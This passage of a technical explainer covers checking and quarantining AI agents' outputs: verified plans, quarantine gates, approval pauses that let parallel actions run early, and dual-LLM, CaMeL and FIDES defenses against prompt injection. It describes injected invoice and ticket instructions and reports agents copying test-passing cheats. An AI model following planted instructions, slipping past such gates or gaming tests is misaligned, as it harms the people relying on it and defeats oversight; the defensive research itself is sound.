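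ContrAgent is limited mainly by what its contracts cover. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, and ContrAgent caught 75.1% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. Giving it perfect information about the most influential fact in the formulas raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that it missed the rest because no contract covered those runs. The same library may therefore catch a smaller share elsewhere than the 98% it caught in the live test.

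Counting violations can mislead too. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it broke at least one rule on every such task. This was mostly due to one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares with no violation were 59%, 26% and 19%. A company would probably care much less about this rule than about a missing supplier check, so it needs to rank its clauses before it draws conclusions from the total number of violations.

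### Checking a plan before the first call

Under the first formula above, a check on one supplier would permit a payment to another, so the author has to add that both calls concern the same supplier. *Soteria* writes this link into its policy rules. One of its airline rules allows each cancellation only after a check on the same reservation confirms that the passenger has taken none of the flights. Another requires the refund amount to come from an earlier look-up of the reservation, which rules out a figure the model made up.

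Soteria also starts earlier than ContrAgent. Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for the possible results. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, then checks that every call meets the tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. For the first check, let Σ be everything the plan has established by a given step, g the condition for taking a branch, and P the precondition of the next tool. The plan passes if

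Σ and g imply P

After each call, the tool's postcondition becomes part of Σ. In one example, a plan was to look up a reservation, calculate its age and cancel it if the customer had booked within the last 24 hours. The plan didn't include a check for flights already taken, so the verifier rejected it before any tool ran.

The agent may depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call during the run. It aborts if a result violates the tool's postcondition, because the proof of the plan relied on that postcondition.

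The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and compared it with three other safeguards and with no safeguard. Soteria had no rule violations, while the best result for any alternative was 93% of tasks without a violation. The table shows how many tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 50 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
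| Retail orders | 114 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The perfect record on violations is partly a matter of definition, since the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, but it still means the enforcement worked as intended. Most of the reduction came from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

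Opus completed 18.6% of the file and document tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without a safeguard if runs with violations count. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to about $0.80. Writing the rules took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. The researchers corrected a model's drafts by hand, and they found more wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

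### Perception contracts

A controller that steers by camera can work safely with imperfect readings if their error has a known bound. A perception contract states such a bound. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the contract as a map M that assigns a set of possible readings to each true state of the system. M must include every reading that the vision module could produce in the conditions the contract covers. The controller must also keep the system within a safe region whichever of those readings it receives.

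Suppose a car must stay within 0.8 meters of the center of its lane, and the contract allows the vision module an error of up to 0.3 meters. If the controller steers back whenever the reading reaches 0.5 meters, it will start before the true distance exceeds 0.8. A real controller needs a further margin for speed and delay. For lane keeping and automated landing, researchers have built such contracts from data and used them to prove properties such as that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies landing by camera, connects them to assume-guarantee reasoning, because the rest of the system assumes that the vision module's error stays within the bound.

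The controller receives only the reading, so it may need a map from readings back to true values. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a model that takes a reading and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. In their experiments, a quadcopter landed safely on its pad when its controller used these sets, but not with a baseline controller that didn't use them.

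The guarantee applies only in the conditions that the contract covers, so data from clear days does not support an error bound for fog. The method also suits steering better than payments. A car can tolerate an error of 0.3 meters, but a company that owes 1,480.00 should not pay 1,840.00, and one swapped or extra digit can change an amount by a large factor.

### Completeness

A producer's output can satisfy each of these contracts and still be missing something, such as the second of two invoices in a file. Asking the producer whether it has finished adds little, because whatever made it overlook the second invoice will probably affect its answer too.

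The gate needs a list of expected work from a source other than the producer. For every item on the list, it should find exactly one result or a stated reason why there is none. Comparing totals is weaker, since one missing invoice and one duplicate cancel out. The choice of list also matters, because when an invoice is missing, a log of incoming files could still match one file to one record, while a list of open orders would show an order without an invoice.

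A contract should also cover required follow-up steps. One rule in Soteria's file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only approves or blocks calls cannot enforce this, because an agent that skips the step makes no call to block. Soteria checks before the run that every successful path through the plan includes the step, and checks again at the end for any required steps not yet done.

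Large projects need a list that many agents can share. In August 2026, Anthropic used dozens of its Claude agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. According to DAPLab (2026), the platform organizes a project as a tree of mathematical statements and tracks which depend on which.

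The agents wrote most of this list. That would normally be a weakness, but it did no harm here because people wrote the statement at the top, and the proof checker accepts that statement only if everything it depends on has a proof. If the agents had left out a necessary step, the top statement would have remained unproved. Few other tasks have a way to test whether a list of subtasks is sufficient.

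### Outputs that carry a proof

The Fermat project also provides the strongest example of an output that a consumer can accept without trusting the producer. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took about eleven days and has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing proofs, so a consumer can know that the theorem follows from those axioms without reading the proof.

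The contract specified the result and let the agents choose the method, so different proofs could satisfy it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community project in 2024 to write a Lean proof of the same theorem. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that Claude's proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument, while he has been working on a more modern proof.

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. The risk of a mismatch is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Stating this takes one line of Lean and uses only elementary arithmetic. A separate program also confirmed that the line matches the version in Mathlib, the community's library of Lean mathematics.

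The risk is greater for the intermediate theorems, which rely on advanced concepts that the agents had to define. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. But a true statement can still differ from the well-known theorem it is named after. Such a difference cannot invalidate the final result, because Lean checks the whole proof, but it could mislead someone who reuses an intermediate theorem elsewhere.

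The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made an invalid proof appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also run its proof through two external checkers, so confidence in it does not depend on one program.

Most outputs cannot carry a proof of everything that matters. A proof could show that the line items add up or that a plan pays only suppliers in the registry, but not that Harlow Paper delivered the goods. The statement being proved is also more likely to be wrong in business settings, as the corrections to Soteria's rules suggest. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can check it against the policy.

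### Open-ended tasks

Critics can object that nobody can write a complete contract for an open-ended task. If a company asks an agent to resolve a supplier's complaint, for example, no formula defines a good resolution. The objection has some force even for narrow tasks, since the contracts for SOPBench missed a quarter of the unsafe runs although that benchmark has written procedures. Leoveanu-Condrei writes that a contract that is too strict makes a system brittle and rules out valid solutions, while one that is too permissive guarantees little.

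One response, from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), is for a contract to define a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one answer or a fixed sequence of tool calls. These outcomes can include a qualified refusal to answer or a referral to a person, and the contract separately limits what the agent may do. For the complaint, the contract could accept a credit, a corrected invoice or a referral, and forbid any credit above 500 euros without approval. This limits how much a bad resolution can cost, but doesn't ensure a good one. The contract also needs a check on referrals, because an agent could otherwise satisfy it by referring every complaint to a person.

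A contract also needs to cover only what the consumer relies on. Reading an invoice can involve poor scans, unfamiliar languages and unusual terms, but the payment program uses only a few fields, and the company can write a clause for each. This works less well when the consumer needs the whole output. If an agent writes a market report for another model that sets prices, a gate can check that the figures match their sources and that every product on the company's list appears, but whether the report draws the right conclusion from those figures is still a matter of judgment.

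## Holding an output in quarantine until it has been checked

A gate may need time to search an invoice, look up a supplier or get a person's judgment, and quarantine holds the record back in the meantime. Quarantine is also called an airlock, after the chamber whose two doors are never open at the same time.

### The states of a record

A quarantine step can work as a small state machine, which is a list of states with the permitted moves between them.

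| State | What the quarantine step does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Stores the record, numbers it and computes a fingerprint of its contents | Held |
| Held | Keeps the record where the consumer cannot reach it | Checked, or returned if time runs out |
| Checked | Logs a verdict on this exact version | Released, returned or discarded |
| Released | Gives the record to the consumer | None |
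| Returned | Sends the record back to the producer or to a person, with a reason | None, because a corrected version enters as a new record |
| Discarded | Closes the record without action and keeps a copy in the log | None |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the record changes.

Suppose the model quotes Harlow Paper's invoice correctly but records the amount as 1840.00. The quarantine step stores this as record 1 and holds it. The gate looks for the amount in the quoted passage, finds 1,480.00 instead, and returns the record to the model with the mismatch as the reason. The model reads the invoice again and outputs 1480.00, which is stored as record 2. The gate then repeats every check, including those that record 1 passed, because the model may have changed other fields as well. The payment program receives nothing until record 2 passes.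 It then pays Harlow Paper 1,480.00 euros.

### Five properties of a working quarantine

The payment program must have no permission to read the holding area. Marking rows "pending" in a shared database is not enough, because a carelessly written query can still return them. Separation matters even more when a model will read the output, because in the override study, labeling a message as unverified made no detectable difference to how often models followed it.

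Quarantine must also have only one way out. Companies can easily create a second one by accident, for example with a script that resends old records after a crash or a screen where staff enter urgent payments by hand.

The gate must release the same value it checked. Otherwise someone could submit a harmless record, wait for approval and then change the amount. The gate can prevent this by keeping its own copy and comparing fingerprints before release. Any conversion, such as from francs to euros, must happen before the check, or the payment program will receive an unchecked figure.

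The gate should release related records together or not at all. If Harlow Paper sends an invoice and then a version with a corrected amount, and the gate releases only the original, the company pays the wrong amount.

Finally, held records need a deadline, because otherwise a bill could go unpaid without anyone noticing. The deadline should fall well before the bill's due date, and a record that reaches it should go to a person, never to the payment program. The gate also has to check a record again if the verdict goes out of date, for example because the company removed the supplier from its registry after the check but before the release.

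### Data pipelines that publish from a branch

Data engineers use a form of quarantine called write-audit-publish. A pipeline writes its new tables to a branch, a separate version of the data, so the main data stays unchanged. If the tables pass an audit there, the system merges the branch into the main data, so readers see all the new tables at once or none of them.

*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes Bauplan, a commercial data platform for AI agents that records each pipeline run on such a branch. Every step of a run creates a commit, a fixed reference to the state of the data at that point, so an audit that names a commit applies to one exact version. Bauplan checks tables against their schemas when the developer writes the code, when the platform plans the run, and during the run. The checks during the run happen before a step reads its input and again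 before the platform stores the output, so a table with a missing column does not reach storage.

Montana and colleagues also describe an error that a schema check can miss. In their example with Titanic passenger records, one step keeps only first- and second-class tickets and another keeps all classes, but both name the column "tclass". An analysis that combines the two tables can look correct but omit passengers. Bauplan lets developers record which step a column came from, which helps readers tell the two columns apart. However, the branch would hold this error back only if the audit checked for it.

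A branch also works as quarantine only if consumers lack permission to read it. An agent that can query any branch can use the tables before the audit.

### Guards between networks

Military and intelligence organizations have long had to move data between networks that they trust to different degrees. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, describes the guards that control this traffic. A guard blocks everything by default and passes only data that fits rules set in advance. It does more than scan a file and forward it:

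- It transforms the content, for example by rewriting it in a standard form, which can remove malicious parts that a scan would miss.
- It breaks the protocol, which means that it ends the sender's connection and passes the data on as a go-between, so the original network traffic never reaches the other side.
- It verifies the data against the security policy and any requirement for approval.

One design places a holding zone between two data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. If any part of the guard fails, the channel should close.

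The invoice gate can use the same method. A program can read the supplier, amount, currency and due date from the model's record, check them, and forward a new record with only those four fields. Any instruction hidden in the source passage is then not passed on.

The guidance warns that more complicated data is harder to verify, so a guard should accept few types of data. A record with four short fields is much easier to verify than a PDF. Even a good guard can only reduce how much information leaks, because a sender can hide information inside valid data in practically unlimited ways. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk, and tells designers to examine the whole flow of data.

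### Research environments that check results before they leave

Some research environments use quarantine in the opposite direction, to keep private data in. Approved researchers analyze records about individuals, such as hospital patients, on a secure system that they cannot copy anything out of themselves. A researcher who wants to publish a table places it in a holding area, where trained staff check whether it could reveal something about a particular person. They might refuse a table if one of its cells counts only two patients.

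Checking each result separately can miss a leak. One table might report that 12 patients in a town have a disease, and a later one that 11 of them are under 90. Each table may seem safe, but together they reveal that exactly one of the patients is 90 or older. The staff therefore need a log of what they have released. An invoice gate needs one too, because a duplicate invoice looks correct until someone compares it with earlier payments.

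### What to do after a failed check

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Duplicates and clearly hostile records | The check was wrong, and a valid invoice goes unpaid |
| Retry with the error | Faults that the model can correct from the invoice | The model changes the record to satisfy the check |
| Repair by program | Faults with only one possible correction | The program guesses |
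| Ask a person | Questions of judgment and unclear cases | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| Continue with less | Consumers that can use part of the data | Someone takes a partial result for a complete one |

Retries need a limit because each one gives a wrong record another chance to pass. If a check misses 10% of wrong records and the model makes a new mistake every time, the chance that a wrong record passes within three attempts is

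1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If a model repeats the same mistake when it retries, the check will probably catch it again, so the bad output is less likely to leave quarantine. The retries then achieve nothing, however.

Automatic repair is safe when the output can mean only one thing. If the invoice states that it uses commas to separate thousands, a program can turn "1,480.00" into 1480.00. Repair becomes dangerous when the program has to choose between interpretations, since "1.480" means 1480 in Germany and 1.48 in the United States. A program that replaces an unknown supplier with the closest name in the registry may turn a fraudulent invoice from "Harlow Papers" into a valid record for Harlow Paper and remove the evidence of fraud.

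*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies this rule to robots. A person signs a mission that states, for example, which package the robot must take to which room. A language model then plans the robot's actions, and a program converts each action to a standard form so that a gate can compare it with the mission. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the program must reject the action or ask for clarification. It must not substitute the nearest known object or take a destination from text in the robot's camera images. Even if a printed notice redirecting a medicine delivery is genuine, only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

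A repaired record should go back to the start of the quarantine step as a new record, and the log should keep the original. A program that repairs records after the check would release unchecked values.

Human review takes a lot of time. The gate described earlier flagged 585 of 10,000 invoices, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 49 hours. Since 495 of the flagged invoices would be correct, reviewers might soon get used to approving them. Reviewers also need to see each invoice next to its record.

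Whether a component can continue while some of its input is in quarantine depends on how it uses that input. A cash-forecasting program can leave out one invoice and report the omission, but a payment program cannot pay an invoice without an amount.

### Failing closed and its price

Sometimes a check produces no result, perhaps because the supplier registry is offline or the gate has crashed. A gate that fails closed then blocks the record, and one that fails open lets it through. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to crash the check.

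Failing closed makes the consumer dependent on everything the gate needs. Suppose the payment program works 99.9% of the time and the gate and the registry each work 99.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, the company can make payments

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 = 98.9% of the time

That is about four days a year without payments, compared with about nine hours for the payment program alone. A delay that long is acceptable for most invoices, but not for a robot that is pressing on someone's arm. The loss of Ariane 5 also showed that shutting down a component is not always safe.

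AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, rejecting them if the mission has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's surroundings is outdated, or the gate itself has an error. Chepuri and Srivastava reserve a few emergency actions that the robot may take without a valid mission: stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position, and ask a person for help. A separate policy states the narrow conditions for each. They also warn that the system can fail open in a hidden way if the gate crashes and the robot's controller carries out the model's raw command as a result.

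Attackers can exploit both gates that fail closed and emergency actions. False warnings could keep a delivery robot stationary all day without causing any accident. Someone could also fill a company's review queue with hundreds of faulty invoices, delaying payments to genuine suppliers. The company can limit the damage by giving each supplier its own queue, so one sender cannot hold up the rest.

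In tests with two language models, planted instructions led the models to propose 109 unauthorized actions in 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109. But in an early run the gate accepted a return to base that it should have blocked. It failed closed only for written conditions, and the mission did not include the intended condition that the battery was low.

### Stop commands that did not stop the action

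Many agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) include a simple form of quarantine, in which the agent pauses before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what these frameworks do during the pause.

Five of the six frameworks pause for approval before an action runs: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, pauses for review only after a tool has run. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work. If the agent had requested another action in the same step, that action ran while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to stop it. For example, if an agent requested a payment to Harlow Paper that needed approval and an e-mail confirming the payment in the same step, the e-mail would go out while the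 payment was still waiting for approval.

Khan showed this with small test programs that did not use a model. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled to run in parallel with the pause ran before the decision. None of the 694 actions that came after the approval or belonged to a later step ran early. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by making every sensitive action wait for its own approval.

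Other stop commands failed too, and in all six frameworks at least one kind of action could still finish after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph repeated work when they resumed after a pause, so a payment made just before the pause could go out twice. Three of the other frameworks avoided this by tracking completed work.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks that tended to make models request several actions at once.

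| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the pause | Same runs with an external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model requested the sensitive action together with a harmless look-up, Khan's program ran the sensitive action in parallel with the approval pause instead of waiting for approval. The table therefore mostly shows how often each model requested actions in parallel, and the 18% total is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

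How often models request several actions at once depends on the task. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models usually made changes one at a time, although GPT-4o combined several changes in 9 of the 52 steps that contained a sensitive action. On five jobs with two parts, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both parts together in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of failed stop commands, but none described an action that ran while a person was deciding.

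Attackers may be able to provoke the failure. Khan planted in a support ticket an instruction to issue a refund, and four models requested the refund alongside look-ups in 121 of 400 runs. The refund went through during the pause in all 121, and in none when Khan added the external gate.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must ask for permission before it acts. It applies four rules:

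1. An action that needs approval waits until a person decides.
2. A rejected action stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
3. An action that the gate has already released cannot go through a second time.
4. No action from a cancelled run can go through.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. A tool that cannot reach the gate does not act. A second program can enforce deadlines by rejecting actions that have waited too long. In a test with a half-second limit, the rejection held even when a valid approval arrived later.

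Initially, an agent could resubmit a held action with the approval requirement switched off, and the gate would release it. A later approval would then release the action a second time. Randomized tests exposed the bug, and Khan fixed it.

SoundGate protects only against actions that pass through it, so a tool that a developer forgot to connect can still act without being checked. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error instead of making a payment.

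Developers have to provide two of the quarantine properties themselves. The first is tying an approval to the contents of the action. SoundGate ties an approval only to a run and a key that the developer chooses, so if the key is just an invoice number, the approval is not tied to the amount. A key computed from the action's details, which is one of the options Khan lists, would tie it to the amount. The second is releasing related actions as a group, which SoundGate does not do because it decides on each action separately.

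### When the receiver has already seen the output

SoundGate can stop an action, but it cannot undo the effect of what a model has already read, which matters when agents share a workspace where rejected work remains visible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

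The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and doing so counted as cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record.

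Rejecting a cheat did much less to stop agents from copying it than hiding it might have. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and most still copied it when the label said "rejected". A note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat and its label also cheated.

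It is hard to tell how much of the 34% came from seeing the cheat, because without any cheat in view the rate was 6% in one group and 44% in another whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that a rejection reduces copying but leaves much of it in place.

Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the code itself shows agents a method that works. A rejection withdraws the permission, but agents can still read the method in the code.

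A rejected output that stays in a model's context (the text it is working from) can still affect what the model does next, as wrong answers did in the override study. In a payment program, a rejected record has no further effect if the program ignores it and has not yet acted on it.

The experiments are limited evidence for quarantine. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops the spread, which is what quarantine would do. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test that a cheat could pass but honest code could not. A model that reads invoices gains nothing comparable by copying a rejected amount. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

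Some of the results support checking an output before anyone sees it. After an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already listed it as accepted.

Replacing an agent that has seen a bad output may also help. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

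This could matter for retries, because a model that corrects its own record usually still has the rejected version in its context. Retrying in a new conversation that includes the invoice and the gate's reason for the rejection, but not the rejected record, might work better, although Vaid did not test this.

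## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the program that acts

Quarantine keeps a bad output away from the component that would use it, but some model still has to read the invoice first, and the sender chose every word of it. Suppose the company has one assistant model read invoices, look up suppliers, make payments and send e-mail. An invoice then arrives with a hidden line telling the model to send company data to an outsider. If the model follows the line, the damage can go well beyond a wrong amount, because the attacker can use any of the model's tools.

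Prompt injection works because the model receives the company's instructions and the text of the invoice as a single sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), who named the attack, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known way to make a model reliably follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore those in another.

### Why filtering the text is not enough

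A filter, often another model, can search each invoice for instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that this makes attacks harder, since the text now has to work on two models, but gives no guarantee. An attacker can also keep trying. If each new version of a hostile invoice has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security.

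Some developers instead mark untrusted text, for example by encoding it differently, and tell the model not to obey anything marked. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that a marking which preserves the text cannot guarantee safety by itself. For any model that obeys plain text, there is a possible model that obeys the marked text in the same way. Safety therefore depends on how the actual model responds to the marking.

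Structural separation assumes that the model reading the invoice will follow the hidden line, and gives that model no means of acting on it. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an open-source agent platform with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When they split the work between two agents with different tools, 2 of the attacks succeeded (0.31%). Putting the text into JSON without splitting the agent let 14.18% succeed, and combining the two measures stopped every attack. The attacks were a fixed set, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows of the split and plans around it.

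### How the dual-LLM pattern works

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant into two models. The privileged model plans the work and holds the tools, but reads only text from trusted sources, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores each result under a name. The privileged model can refer to a result by name without seeing its content, which programmers call passing by reference.

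Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay Harlow Paper's latest invoice:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the invoice and store it as `$INVOICE`.
2. The controller stores the text and reports only that `$INVOICE` now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and due date in `$INVOICE`.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$RECORD`.
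5. The privileged model asks the payment tool to pay Harlow Paper according to `$RECORD`.
6. The controller replaces the name with the stored values and makes the payment.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, in step 4. That model may follow it, but can only return a false record. The original invoice example has a simple form of this separation, because the payment program is ordinary code and cannot follow instructions in text. The dual-LLM pattern is for systems in which a model has to decide what happens next.

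Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never reads the quarantined model's answers. If the answer must come from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it does and pass it on. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also fails if an attacker persuades the user to paste hostile text into a request.

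Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap, which Willison describes. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model reads the address from the notes, and anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker's address. An invoice could redirect a payment in the same way if the assistant took the supplier's bank account from it.

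### Labels that travel with each value

In Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, based only on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each new value came from, and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record a value's source and who may read it. Each tool has a rule based on these tags. For example, the e-mail tool may send to a trusted address, but CaMeL asks the user before sending to any other.

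FIDES, from Microsoft, works on the same principle. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. When a tool runs, its result takes the combined label of everything that went into it:

label of result = label of the call ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of the data the tool read

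When texts are combined, the operator ⊔ computes the label of the result. For integrity, it gives "trusted" only if every part is trusted. For confidentiality, it keeps only the readers who may read every part. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dora another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that combines them.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. The basic integrity rule allows an action with lasting effects only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The basic confidentiality rule allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who receives it may read it. A developer can relax the integrity rule for individual arguments. For the invoice, the company might choose these rules:

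| Part of the payment | Source | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The employee's request | Trusted | Must be trusted |
| Bank account | The registry entry for the supplier the employee named | Trusted | Must be trusted |
| Amount | The quarantined model's reading of the invoice | Untrusted | May be untrusted up to 5,000 euros |
| Payment reference | The quarantined model's reading of the invoice | Untrusted | May be untrusted |

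The account is trusted only because the employee named the supplier. If the assistant looked up a name from the invoice instead, the account would be untrusted, because the sender would have chosen the registry entry.

A model's own output needs a label too. Nobody can tell for certain which words in the model's context influenced a reply, so FIDES gives the reply the combined label of everything the model has read. A single untrusted e-mail would then block most later actions. To avoid this, FIDES shows the planning model only a name in place of any value that would lower the model's trust level if read, and leaves other values visible.

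### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of agent tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They counted successful attacks after removing cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and measured task completion without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
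|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped all attacks on both agents. Hiding values mainly helped recover some of the usefulness lost to the rules. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with rules. FIDES did worse on travel, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the named values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16.

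Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where hostile text could appear. A company would have to work that out for itself, and if it wrongly marked a field as trusted, attackers could use that field to get past the defense.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy to resist. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks with every model, even with the rules switched off. They then simulated a worse case in which any sub-agent that received hostile text carried out the attacker's instructions. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is stronger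 evidence for enforcement than the original benchmark results, because the rules blocked the attacks even when sub-agents followed the attacker's instructions.

### How much an answer can carry

Willison's exception for fixed categories is safe to the extent that a short answer cannot hold an instruction. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
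|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight actions | 8 | 3 bits |
| An amount from 0.01 to 50,000.00 | 5 million | About 22 bits |
| 100 characters from a standard keyboard | 95¹⁰⁰ | About 657 bits |

An attacker can fit an instruction into 100 characters of free text, but not into a choice among eight actions the company wrote. FIDES can add a value's type to its label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must create a calendar entry if any of three e-mails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a named value, which goes to the calendar without the planning model reading it. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo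 tests, so the results above are not evidence for it.

Information also accumulates across small answers. Twenty choices among eight options can carry 60 bits, so a plan that has the quarantined model return one letter at a time could rebuild a whole instruction. The system therefore has to limit both the size of each answer and the number of answers the planning model may read.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer can do. Suppose the quarantined model chooses one of eight actions for each invoice, such as paying now, waiting for the due date, or asking a person. A hostile invoice cannot add a ninth action, but it can make the model choose "pay now" when the right answer was "ask a person". The company therefore has to consider what would happen if the sender could choose any of the eight actions.

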